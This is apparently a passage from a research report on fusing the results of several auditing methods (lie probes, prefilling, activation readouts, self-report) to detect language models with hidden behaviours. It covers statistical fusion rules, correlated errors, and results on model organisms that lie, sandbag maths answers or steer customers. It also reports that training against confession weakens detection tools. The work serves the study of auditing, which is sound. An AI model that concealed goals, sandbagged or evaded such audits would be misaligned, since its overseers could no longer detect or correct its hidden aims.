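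A single poor method can make either rule perform badly. Dropping the readout from the "any" rule would reduce the share of clean models it flags from 33.0% to 16.2%, and the rule would still catch 89.6% of bad ones. The "all" rule cannot catch more bad models than its least sensitive method, which here is prefilling at 35%.

Counting rules are easy to explain and need no weights, but the auditor still needs error rates to choose a sensible threshold k. If one method is unavailable, perhaps because an outside auditor has no access to activations, the same k becomes stricter. Abdelkader and colleagues note that the threshold must change when reports are missing.

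### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Counting treats all pairs of flags alike, although some pairs are much stronger evidence than others. A more precise rule uses the joint likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood ratio of the whole set of results. If the methods are independent, this is the product of their separate ratios:

Λ = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose only the probe and the self-report flag a model. The product is 12 × 6 × 0.66 × 0.63, or about 30. The odds before the audit were 1 to 99, so the odds afterwards are about 30 to 99, a probability of about 23%. If the auditor left out the two methods that did not flag the model, the product would be 72 and the probability 42%.

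When exactly two methods flag the model, the joint ratio ranges from about 4 (readout and self-report) to 58 (probe and prefilling). When only the readout flags it, the joint ratio is 0.31, because the other methods' failure to flag the model outweighs the readout's flag. This result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 1% to about 0.3%, yet the "any" rule would still fail the model.

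The joint likelihood ratio is the right quantity to use because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose an auditor can accept a false-positive rate of at most 1%. No rule within that limit catches more bad models than flagging every model whose joint likelihood ratio is above a suitable threshold.

Four yes/no methods can produce 16 combinations of results. The likelihood ratio of a combination is the share of problematic models that flagging it would catch, divided by the share of sound models that it would wrongly flag. To catch as many problematic models as possible within a false-positive limit, the auditor should flag the combination with the highest ratio first and continue down the list until reaching the limit.

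In the example, flagging every combination with a ratio above 20 catches 52.8% of bad models and flags 0.78% of clean ones. The best counting rule within the 1% limit requires three flags and catches only 32.7%. (To use the rest of the budget exactly, the auditor would have to flag some models with the next-best combination at random.)

The auditor can also set the threshold by weighing the harm from each kind of error. If missing a bad model is 50 times as harmful as failing a clean one, expected harm is lowest when the auditor flags every model with Λ above 99 / 50, or about 2. A flag from the probe alone has a ratio of 2.2, just above that threshold. An auditor who can't estimate the base rate and the harms can set a limit on false positives instead, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) recommends for sensor networks.

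The lemma has two conditions that audits may not meet. First, it applies to the true joint ratio, which equals the product of the methods' separate ratios only when the methods are independent. If two methods respond to the same signal, the product counts that signal twice. Second, the lemma assumes that the auditor knows how likely each result is for a bad model, but this varies between bad models. In the probe results described earlier, a flag had a ratio of about 20 for a typical model organism but 2.5 for the one that hides maths errors. A rule that is best for one kind of hidden behaviour may therefore be poor for another.

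### Chair–Varshney weights

Products become sums when the auditor takes logarithms. Chair and Varshney published the resulting rule for yes/no detectors in 1986. With fᵢ for the false-positive rate and "ln" for the natural logarithm, it is

log-odds = ln(base rate / (1 − base rate)) + Σ ln(tᵢ / fᵢ) over methods that flag + Σ ln((1 − tᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)) over methods that do not

For a model flagged only by the probe and the self-report, this gives −4.595 + 2.485 + 1.792 − 0.411 − 0.470 = −1.199, which converts from log-odds to 23% again. A readout flag adds 0.92 to the log-odds and a prefilling flag adds 2.86, so a prefilling flag counts about three times as much, although prefilling catches fewer bad models.

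Researchers have also used the rule outside sensor networks. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) applies it to detectors of infection in newborns. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015) uses it to combine writing style, app use, web browsing and location to check who is using a phone. According to the paper, the probabilities needed for the ideal threshold are not available in practice, so it sets the threshold in other ways, such as by fixing the false-alarm rate.

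True-positive rates are usually harder to obtain than false-positive rates. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) explains that a sensor's false-alarm rate depends on its threshold and on background noise, which engineers can measure, but its detection rate depends on the unknown event. Audits have the same problem because a developer can collect clean models more easily than models with realistic hidden aims.

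Even if the rates are exactly right, the rule is optimal only for the yes/no results it receives. A probe score just above the threshold gets the same weight as one far above it. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) also cautions that a system built this way may not be optimal overall. The best threshold for a method used alone may not be the best one when its flags are combined with those of other methods.

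### Averaging standardised scores

An auditor can keep the graded scores by putting them on a common scale. The usual way is to standardise each one:

zᵢ = (score − average score of clean models) / standard deviation of clean models' scores

A z of 2 means the score is two standard deviations above the clean average. The auditor then averages the z-scores and flags a model if the result exceeds a threshold. This rule needs only clean models, apart from any bad ones used to test it.

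The weakness of a plain average is that it gives every method the same weight. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for bad and clean models. If bad models average 2 standard deviations above clean ones on the probe, the probe has an AUROC of 0.92. If they average only 0.5 above on a readout, the readout has an AUROC of 0.64. The plain average of the two has an AUROC of 0.89, which is worse than the probe alone. Weights in proportion to the separations, 2 and 0.5, are the best possible in this case and give 0.93. Adding a weak method can therefore make the combined score less accurate unless the auditor gives that method a low weight.

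Finding those weights again requires knowing how far apart bad and clean models are, which is difficult. *Quantized Fusion Rules for Energy-Based Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) describes the same problem for sensors. The best weights depend on each sensor's signal strength, which the receiver does not know, so the paper proposes simpler rules, including one with equal weights.

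### Logistic regression on the scores

Logistic regression learns the weights from models whose status is known. It has the same form as a linear probe, but its inputs are the methods' results instead of activations:

P(bad) = σ(b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₙsₙ)

The Chair–Varshney rule is a special case. If each s is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, the rates in the example give a constant b₀ of −7.15 and weights of 3.35 for the probe, 3.27 for prefilling, 1.39 for the readout and 2.60 for the self-report. A model flagged by the probe and the self-report has log-odds of −7.15 + 3.35 + 2.60 = −1.20, which is again a probability of 23%.

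Regression improves on computing the weights by hand because it accepts graded scores and fits all the weights together, so two methods that largely repeat each other split the weight instead of each getting it in full. But it needs labelled cases, and audits have few. Abdelkader and colleagues warn that a small error on training data does not establish the false-alarm rate on a new set of sensors. Similarly, fitting a formula to a few dozen model organisms does not establish its false-alarm rate on a model whose behaviour nobody planted.

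The regression's constant can also mislead, because it reflects how common bad models were in the training data. If half of those models were bad, the regression would give the same model a 97% probability of being bad instead of 23%. To correct for a base rate of 1%, the auditor subtracts ln 99, or about 4.6, from the constant.

### Dempster–Shafer combination

Likelihood ratios require error rates, but an auditor may have only a rough sense of how much a result supports a conclusion. Dempster–Shafer theory lets the auditor leave part of their belief uncommitted. For each source of evidence, the auditor divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of possibilities. Given a probe result, they might put 0.6 on "hidden behaviour" and leave the remaining 0.4 on "either", which covers both hidden behaviour and its absence.

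Dezert and Smarandache, in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, give the rule for merging two independent sources:

m(B) = [sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs where X and Y overlap in exactly B] / (1 − K)

K is the conflict, the total of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs X and Y that cannot both be true. The division rescales the remaining values so that they add up to 1. If a self-report assigns 0.5 to "hidden behaviour" and 0.5 to "either", combining it with the probe above gives 0.8 for "hidden behaviour" and 0.2 for "either", with no conflict. The result does not depend on how common hidden behaviours are among models, unless the auditor adds that base rate as another source.

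The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a case where the rule gives an absurd answer. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calculates the conflict as 0.9999. The only remaining mass is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for a tumour, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives exactly 1. The combined diagnosis is therefore a brain tumour with 100% certainty, although both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely. If the doctors had no diagnosis in common, the conflict would be 1 and the rule would divide zero by zero.

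An auditor could run into this when methods disagree about what a model is hiding. A readout might assign 99% to flattery and a self-report 99% to sabotage, with each assigning the remaining 1% to a secret loyalty. Much of the problem comes from each method assigning zero to the other's top hypothesis. If each instead assigned 0.1% to the other's top hypothesis and 98.9% to its own, the combined result would be about 48% for flattery, 48% for sabotage and 5% for secret loyalty.

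*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) traces the problem to the assumption that the sources are fully reliable, and describes discounting them before combining them. If the auditor trusts each method at 90%, each mass shrinks by a tenth and the remaining 0.1 goes to "any of these". With Zadeh's original numbers, flattery and sabotage then get 47% each and secret loyalty gets 1%. The paper also describes a version of the rule that does not rescale and includes the conflict in the result. That would suit an audit, where strong disagreement between methods is a reason to investigate further. Discounting still requires a figure for each method's reliability, so the methods still need testing.

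### Combining p-values

A p-value is the probability that a clean model would score at least as high as the audited one. Estimating it requires no bad models. If 3 of 99 clean models score at least as high, the usual estimate is (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. The number of clean models limits how small this estimate can be. With 20 clean models, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.05.

Fisher's method multiplies the p-values. For n independent methods, it computes

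X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which gives the chance of so large a value if the model is clean. Stouffer's method converts each p-value to the corresponding z-score of a bell curve, adds the z-scores and divides by √n. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by n. Unlike the other two, it remains valid however the methods are correlated.

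These rules respond to different patterns of evidence. The table compares four fairly weak signals with one strong signal among three uninformative ones.

| Method | p = 0.04, 0.30, 0.20, 0.08 | p = 0.0004, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Stouffer | 0.012 | 0.047 |
| Bonferroni | 0.16 | 0.0016 |

Stouffer's method works best here when a behaviour leaves weak evidence in every auditing method's results, and Bonferroni works best when only one auditing method can detect it. Auditors don't know in advance which to expect, so they should choose the rule before seeing the results. Picking the smallest of the three combined p-values afterwards would raise the false-positive rate.

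A combined p-value of 0.012 means that results this extreme would be rare for clean models. They might be nearly as rare for bad ones, so the p-value does not mean that the model has a 1.2% chance of being clean.

### Averaging e-values

*E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) studies a measure of evidence that is easier to combine. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average over clean models is at most 1. A large e-value is evidence against the model being clean, because a clean model gets an e-value of c or more with probability at most 1/c.

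Likelihood ratios are e-values. The probe in the example gives a clean model a ratio of 12 in 5% of cases and 0.42 in the other 95%, for an average of 12 × 0.05 + 0.42 × 0.95 = 1. This average stays at 1 even if the true-positive rate of 60% is only a guess. A bad guess makes the e-value less useful for catching bad models, but the guarantee still holds because it depends only on the false-positive rate. This helps when clean models are easier to find than bad ones.

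The auditor can combine e-values by averaging them. If several numbers each have an expected value of at most 1, so does their average, even when the numbers are correlated. Vovk and Wang prove that, when the combined value is above 1, no other rule that treats the methods alike and is valid under every form of dependence can give a higher value than the average. A weighted average is also valid if the auditor fixes the weights in advance.

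Averaging is safer than multiplying, but it can give much weaker evidence. When only the probe and the self-report flag a model, the e-values are 12, 0.66, 0.63 and 6. Their average is 4.8, and their product is about 30. Under a rule of thumb that Vovk and Wang take from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, 4.8 is "substantial" evidence and 30 is "strong". If all four methods flag the model, the average is 9.5 and the product is 3,150. An average can never exceed its largest entry, so agreement among methods raises it much less than it raises a product.

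Multiplying e-values is valid if they are independent, or under the weaker condition that each one averages at most 1 over clean models with any given set of earlier results. To meet the weaker condition, the auditor would need to know how often the self-report falsely flags clean models that the probe flagged, and how often it falsely flags clean models that the probe passed.

Without that information, the guarantee for the average may be too weak to use. The auditor could flag a model only when the average is at least 100 to keep false positives to 1%, or at least 10 to keep them to 10%. The average of the four methods in the example can't reach even 10, so the rule would never flag a model. Graded scores could produce larger e-values, but only if the auditor has tested enough clean models to show that extreme scores are rare among them.

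## How much evidence is lost when the signals are correlated?

Most of the figures in the previous section assumed independent errors, and even a moderate correlation can change them a lot. In the earlier example, the probe wrongly flags 5% of clean models and the self-report wrongly flags 10%. If their errors are independent, both flag the same clean model 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of r, the rate is

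P(both flag) = f₁f₂ + r × √(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂))

For r = 0.3 this gives 2.5%, five times as high. With the same correlation among bad models, two flags have a likelihood ratio of about 18 instead of 72. If the base rate is 1%, two flags then raise the probability of a hidden behaviour to 15% instead of 42%.

### Correlation within each class

The correlation in this formula is the within-class correlation, which an auditor calculates separately for clean models and for bad ones. The correlation across all models can be misleading, because the scores of two good methods correlate when both give high scores to most bad models and low scores to most clean ones.

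Suppose two methods each have a variance of 1 within each class, and bad models average d standard deviations above clean ones on both. If a share π of the models are bad, then

overall correlation = (r + π(1 − π)d²) / (1 + π(1 − π)d²)

With d = 2, no within-class correlation and equal numbers of bad and clean models, the overall correlation is 0.5. If only 1% of the models are bad, it falls to 0.04, although the methods are the same.

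Detection can improve as the overall correlation between signals rises. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* simulated diseases with two risk factors, keeping each factor's effect on the odds of disease fixed. As the factors' correlation across the whole population rose from −0.2 to 0.4, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.68, because the higher correlation moved the sick and healthy groups further apart. An auditor who dropped one of two methods because their overall correlation was high might therefore discard useful evidence.

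Within-class correlation measures how much the methods share mistakes, which are false alarms among clean models and misses among bad ones. An auditor can estimate it by subtracting each method's average score for each class before correlating the methods' scores.

### The effective number of signals

A simple formula shows how much correlation costs when an auditor averages several scores. Take n scores, each with a variance of 1 and each pair with a within-class correlation of r. The variance of their sum is the n individual variances plus a covariance of r for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

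variance of average = (n + n(n − 1)r) / n² = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m independent scores has a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of signals:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of scores | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

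The effective number of scores cannot exceed 1/r, however many the auditor adds. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar bounds for forecasts and other estimates with correlated errors.

Researchers have applied the formula to panels of language models that judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

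The effective number is limited as a guide to an audit because it ignores how good each signal is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an effective number of 1.4 for three leading models and 3.8 for a panel of eleven that included weaker ones. Yet the majority vote of the three was right more often, 93.3% of the time against 91.5% for the eleven.

Second, an average correlation can hide different patterns. If two of four scores are identical and the others are independent, the average correlation over the six pairs is 1/6. The formula gives an effective number of 2.7, but an auditor who notices the duplicate and drops it has three independent signals. Hossain and colleagues also found that when mistakes were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

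### Four correlated scores

Suppose an auditor has four scores, each with a variance of 1 among clean models and among bad ones, and bad models average 1 standard deviation higher on each score. The auditor averages the scores and sets a threshold that flags 1% of clean models.

| Scores used | Bad models caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| One | 9% |
| Four, independent | 37% |
| Four, correlation 0.6 | 13% |

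With one score, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the clean average and 1.33 above the bad average, so the score catches 9% of bad models. Averaging four independent scores halves the spread, which doubles the separation between the clean and bad averages to 2 standard deviations. If the scores have a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent scores is 4 / 2.8 = 1.43 and the separation is √1.43 = 1.20. Adding three methods then raises the share of bad models caught by about four percentage points, compared with 28 if the scores were independent.

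The 13% applies only if the auditor has set the threshold correctly. If the auditor calculates the threshold as though the scores were independent, the average will exceed it for about 8% of clean models instead of 1%.

The overstatement is worse when an auditor multiplies likelihood ratios. If scores follow bell curves and bad models average 1 standard deviation higher, a score of x has a likelihood ratio of e^(x − 0.5), so a score of 2 has a ratio of about 4.5. If all four scores are 2, multiplying their ratios gives e⁶, or about 403. With a correlation of 0.6 between the scores, the correct ratio is e^(6/2.8), or about 8.5.

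With a base rate of 1%, the first figure implies an 80% probability that the model is bad, and the second implies 8%. An auditor who ignored the correlation would report that the model probably has a hidden behaviour when it very likely does not.

In this symmetrical case, the auditor only needs to divide the logarithm of the combined ratio by 1 + (n − 1)r. When the methods differ in quality or in how strongly they are correlated, they need different weights.

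### The best weights

For scores that follow bell curves with the same variances and correlations in both classes, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the list of differences between the average scores of bad and clean models, and Σ is the table, or matrix, of within-class variances and covariances. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight of scores that repeat each other. For two scores with a variance of 1 and separations d₁ and d₂, the weights are proportional to

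w₁ = d₁ − r d₂ and w₂ = d₂ − r d₁

The separation D of the weighted score is given by

D² = d₁² + (d₂ − r d₁)² / (1 − r²)

The last term is what the second method adds. It depends on how far the second score is from what you would expect given the first. D is the Mahalanobis distance, which *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991) uses to explain how much an extra expert contributes when their errors correlate with the existing experts' errors.

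The table shows some invented methods that an auditor might add to a probe with a separation of 2.

| Second method | Its separation | Correlation with probe | Its weight, if the probe's is 1 | Combined separation | Bad models caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 2.00 | 37% |
| Weak readout | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Similar probe | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.00 | 37% |
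| Strong independent method | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.69 | 64% |
| Poorer similar probe | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.65 | 2.43 | 54% |

On its own, the similar probe is much better than the readout, but it adds nothing to the first probe because its 1.8 is exactly what you would predict from the first probe (0.9 × 2). The weak readout adds a little because its errors are unrelated to the first probe's. Testing each method by itself therefore can't show which methods belong in the audit.

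The last row has a negative weight, which happens whenever d₂ is less than r × d₁. For example, both probes might give higher scores to models with a dramatic writing style, whether or not they lie. If the weaker probe mostly measures style, subtracting part of its score from the stronger probe's score helps remove the effect of style.

If the first probe reads 2, that reading alone gives a likelihood ratio of 7.4. If the poorer probe reads 1.2, its average for bad models, the joint ratio rises to 19. But if the poorer probe also reads 2, the joint ratio falls to 1.5. The second high score makes a hidden behaviour less likely than the first score alone suggested, because style is now a better explanation for both scores.

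Negative weights are risky because they depend on an accurate estimate of the correlation. If an auditor measures a correlation of 0.9 across 20 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.96. If the true correlation is 0.76, the weights in the table give a separation of 1.85, which is worse than using the first probe alone. With so few labelled cases, an auditor may do better by dropping the weaker probe.

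### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Auditors might try to avoid correlated errors by having separate teams build the methods. Software engineers hoped to do the same with N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from one specification and the system follows the majority of their outputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and people are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

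Multi-version programming was appealing because the programs were assumed to fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before they accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further random tests and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

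Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 127 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Shared teaching does not seem to explain these overlaps, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed each appeared in programs from both universities.

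The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other problems. Voting still helped on average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

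### Why separate designs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that even programs written independently can fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. For any one input, two programs chosen at random fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this over all inputs:

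P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the answer under independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under changing conditions. Suppose each coin lands tails 40% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other, and the conditions are equally common. Each coin then lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability (0.16 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.26 instead of 0.25.

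The difference is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In an invented example from the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but they fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

In an audit, the hidden behaviours take the place of the inputs. Suppose half of them are easy and half are hard, and each method misses an easy one 10% of the time and a hard one 70% of the time, or 40% on average. If the methods' errors were independent, all four would miss a behaviour 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the time. The true rate is (0.1⁴ + 0.7⁴) / 2 = 12%, and nearly all of those misses are hard behaviours. The within-class correlation between two methods' misses is 0.375, even though the methods have no common flaw.

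The same reasoning applies to running one method repeatedly. A hundred answers prefilled with the same opening are not a hundred independent tests, because the opening may be poorly suited to eliciting the model's hidden behaviour, which would affect every answer.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a voting system would need to keep its failure rate below one in a billion. They assumed an average program failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and a plausible spread of difficulty. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under their model the system needed 17.

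When more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. An audit that requires a majority of methods to flag a model has the same problem. If each method catches a hard behaviour 30% of the time, a majority of three catches it 22% of the time and a majority of five catches it 16% of the time.

Varying difficulty may not be the only cause of shared errors. In Kohli's study, differences in how much human annotators disagreed about an item explained only 7% of the gap between the judges' accuracy and that of independent judges. This is weak evidence against Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, because models may find different items hard than people do. But it suggests that an auditor cannot remove the correlation by sorting cases by how hard they look to people.

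### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that the same inputs are hard for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately work in different ways. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an input under methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

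Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Two audit methods might each miss 10% of one half of hidden behaviours and 70% of the other half, or 40% overall. If their misses were independent across all behaviours, both methods would miss 16% of them. If the misses are independent only within each half, both methods miss 25% when the same half is hard for both, and 7% (0.1 × 0.7) when opposite halves are hard. An auditor who tests each method by itself would measure the same 40% miss rate in either case.

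This is possible, but an auditor can't assume it. The 2001 review says there was no way at the time to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The benefit also depends on the fusion rule. Deliberate variety helps most clearly when one success is enough, as with the "any" rule. For systems that need two successes out of three, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix that avoided conditions nobody could check in practice.

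The closest parallel to an audit is a study of people searching for faults in railway signalling programs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested how the programs behaved. Each of the two programs contained eight planted faults.

In the second program, code readers and testers each usually found some faults that the other group usually missed. Code readers missed one fault 81% of the time, while testers missed it 28% of the time. For another fault, code readers had a miss rate of 15% and testers had one of 94%. The researchers used the miss rates for each fault to calculate how many faults would remain after two searches.

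| Two searches | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

One search of each kind was best for both programs, even though testing was the weaker method. The combination did better than independence would predict in the second program but slightly worse in the first, so mixing methods helped there even without a negative covariance. The figures rest on only 16 faults and on the assumption that two people searching for the same fault succeed or fail independently.

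Miss rates for broad types of fault were almost as informative as rates for each fault. Code readers missed 70% of faults involving a particular kind of train route and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55%. Using only these four rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that one round of code reading and one of testing would together miss 18.8% of faults across both programs, compared with 18.9% from the full data. For two rounds of code reading, the same method gave 20.7% instead of 24.4%, because it didn't account for differences in difficulty within each type. An auditor could make this calculation with miss rates for each kind of hidden behaviour, but not with a single average rate for each auditing method.

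## Do the auditing methods fail on the same models?

The methods often fail on the same models, but not always. Nobody has run probes, prefilling, activation readouts and trained self-report on the same set of bad and clean models. The evidence comes from comparisons of a few methods at a time and from studies of what the methods share.

Hollinsworth and colleagues made the closest comparison. They scored the same 2,442 lies and 3,223 honest denials with three detectors: their probe, an activation oracle, and the model's preference for "Yes" or "No". The last is a simple form of self-report, without the extra training. The table shows the share of lies that each detector caught while flagging at most 2% of an organism's honest denials.

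| What the organism does | Probe | Activation oracle | Yes/no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers business customers to one cloud provider | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 48% | 92% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 25% | 88% | 61% |
| Promotes itself | 17% | 44% | 43% |
| Dodges requests that could harm animals | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 37% | 31% | 28% |
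| Gives Anthropic researchers only praise | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Gets maths questions in English wrong | 5% | 6% | 6% |

All three detectors did best on the cloud-provider organism and worst on the maths organism. Across the eight organisms, the catch rates of the oracle and the yes/no preference correlate at 0.98, so the two are close to duplicates. The probe's catch rates correlate at 0.58 with the oracle's and 0.64 with the preference's. These lower correlations are imprecise because there are only eight organisms, and the 95% confidence interval for 0.58 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9.

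Eckhardt and Lee's argument about hard inputs applies to these numbers. On average, the probe misses 60% of lies, the oracle 48% and the preference 57%. If the misses were independent across all lies, all three would miss the same 17% of lies. If they are independent only within each organism, that figure is 27%, and the maths organism accounts for 40% of those lies. The real figure is probably higher, because the detectors are also likely to miss the same lies within an organism.

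### Goals that the model does not recognise as its own

A lie detector depends on what the model believes at that moment, so its performance can vary with the setting. With the cloud-provider organism, the probe's AUROC was 0.997 for business customers, where the hidden goal is active, and 0.75 for free customers, where it is not.

The results of other tests also depended on the line in the instructions that gives the customer type. With business customers, the model organism recommended its favoured provider in 158 of 159 answers, and a password that makes it reveal its goal worked in 99 of 100 attempts. With free customers, the figures were 0 of 159 and 1 of 100. The model organism therefore behaves normally with free customers, almost never confesses and rarely appears to be lying. These three results agree, but they count as a single observation because they all come from the same setting.

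Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the model as adopting a different persona, or character, in each setting, and suggest that the free-customer persona may not believe it has a hidden goal. The AUROC of 0.75 is still above chance. This could reflect a trace of the other persona, or the probe could be reacting to the topic, since only the denials of the real goal concern cloud providers.

The maths organism is harder to interpret. The probe's AUROC on it was only 0.63, and changing the probe's design made little difference. All four types that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried scored between 0.60 and 0.64. They suggest that the organism's training may be partly responsible. In its reasoning, it tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas the gender organisms write that they know the user's gender. The maths organism may therefore represent its goal as a fact about its training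 rather than as something it is doing.

An activation oracle provided a cross-check on the probe. The maths organism was the hardest for both methods, which fits the idea that the organism does not fully believe it has the goal. But the oracle's AUROC was 0.80, clearly above the probe's. If the activations contained nothing relevant, the oracle should have scored about 0.5, so at least part of the failure came from the probe itself. The cross-check was limited, though, because the oracle read activations from the same transcript, after the same follow-up question.

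In a second experiment, the researchers put an example of each organism's behaviour earlier in the conversation. For the maths organism, this was a maths question and its own wrong answer. The probe's AUROC then rose from 0.63 to 0.93, and it also rose on the other seven organisms. This suggests that a reminder can help the probe detect a hidden goal. However, the lies followed an example of misbehaviour, while the honest denials followed the organism's answers to questions from other domains, so some of the rise may come from the probe detecting the earlier bad answer. An auditor who does not know what the model is hiding also would not know which reminder to use.

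Some models may show a behaviour without having any belief about it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The developers of one set of sandbagging models wrote that these "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." If a model has no such belief, a lie probe has no lie to detect, and the model has no knowledge to reveal in a prefilled confession or a self-report. Behavioural tests, such as comparing the model's scores under different conditions, do not depend on its beliefs in the same way.

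### A base model that confesses too easily

Poor self-knowledge can also cause false alarms that several methods share. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes/no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, AuditBench's main base model, and to a version trained to exploit errors in reward models. The ordinary model falsely confessed on four questions, including whether it has a hidden objective. The trained version also said it has a hidden objective, but it denied having a "secret objective", gave false denials on seven other questions, and falsely claimed to want to take over the world. Since both models said they have a hidden objective, that answer is no evidence of which one has been tampered with.

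Some models make false confessions more often than others. Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B confessed in 17.5–20% of answers when asked about four AuditBench behaviours that it does not have, while two Qwen models confessed in 0–2.5%. A tendency to say yes could cause false alarms from direct questions, prefilled openings and self-reports, so agreement among those methods would be weaker evidence on Llama than on Qwen. It can also make lie probes less reliable when researchers use a model's own reports to decide which answers are lies.

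A model that gives weak answers to ordinary questions may still have the relevant knowledge. The introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues did at least as well as any other tool on AuditBench's Llama targets, including those trained not to confess, so training such an adapter can evidently bring out information that questioning does not.

### Training against confession

Training a model not to confess might defeat questioning and prefilling but leave its activations readable. AuditBench suggests that the protection is only partial. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their target models against hostile prompts and prefilled openings, but not against tools that read or alter activations. The table compares the average of five such tools with ordinary chat.

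| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

KTO, which also penalises confessions, removed the advantage of the activation tools. The average success rate across all tool configurations was 51.3% on the easiest combination in the table (first row) and 22.2% on the hardest (last row).

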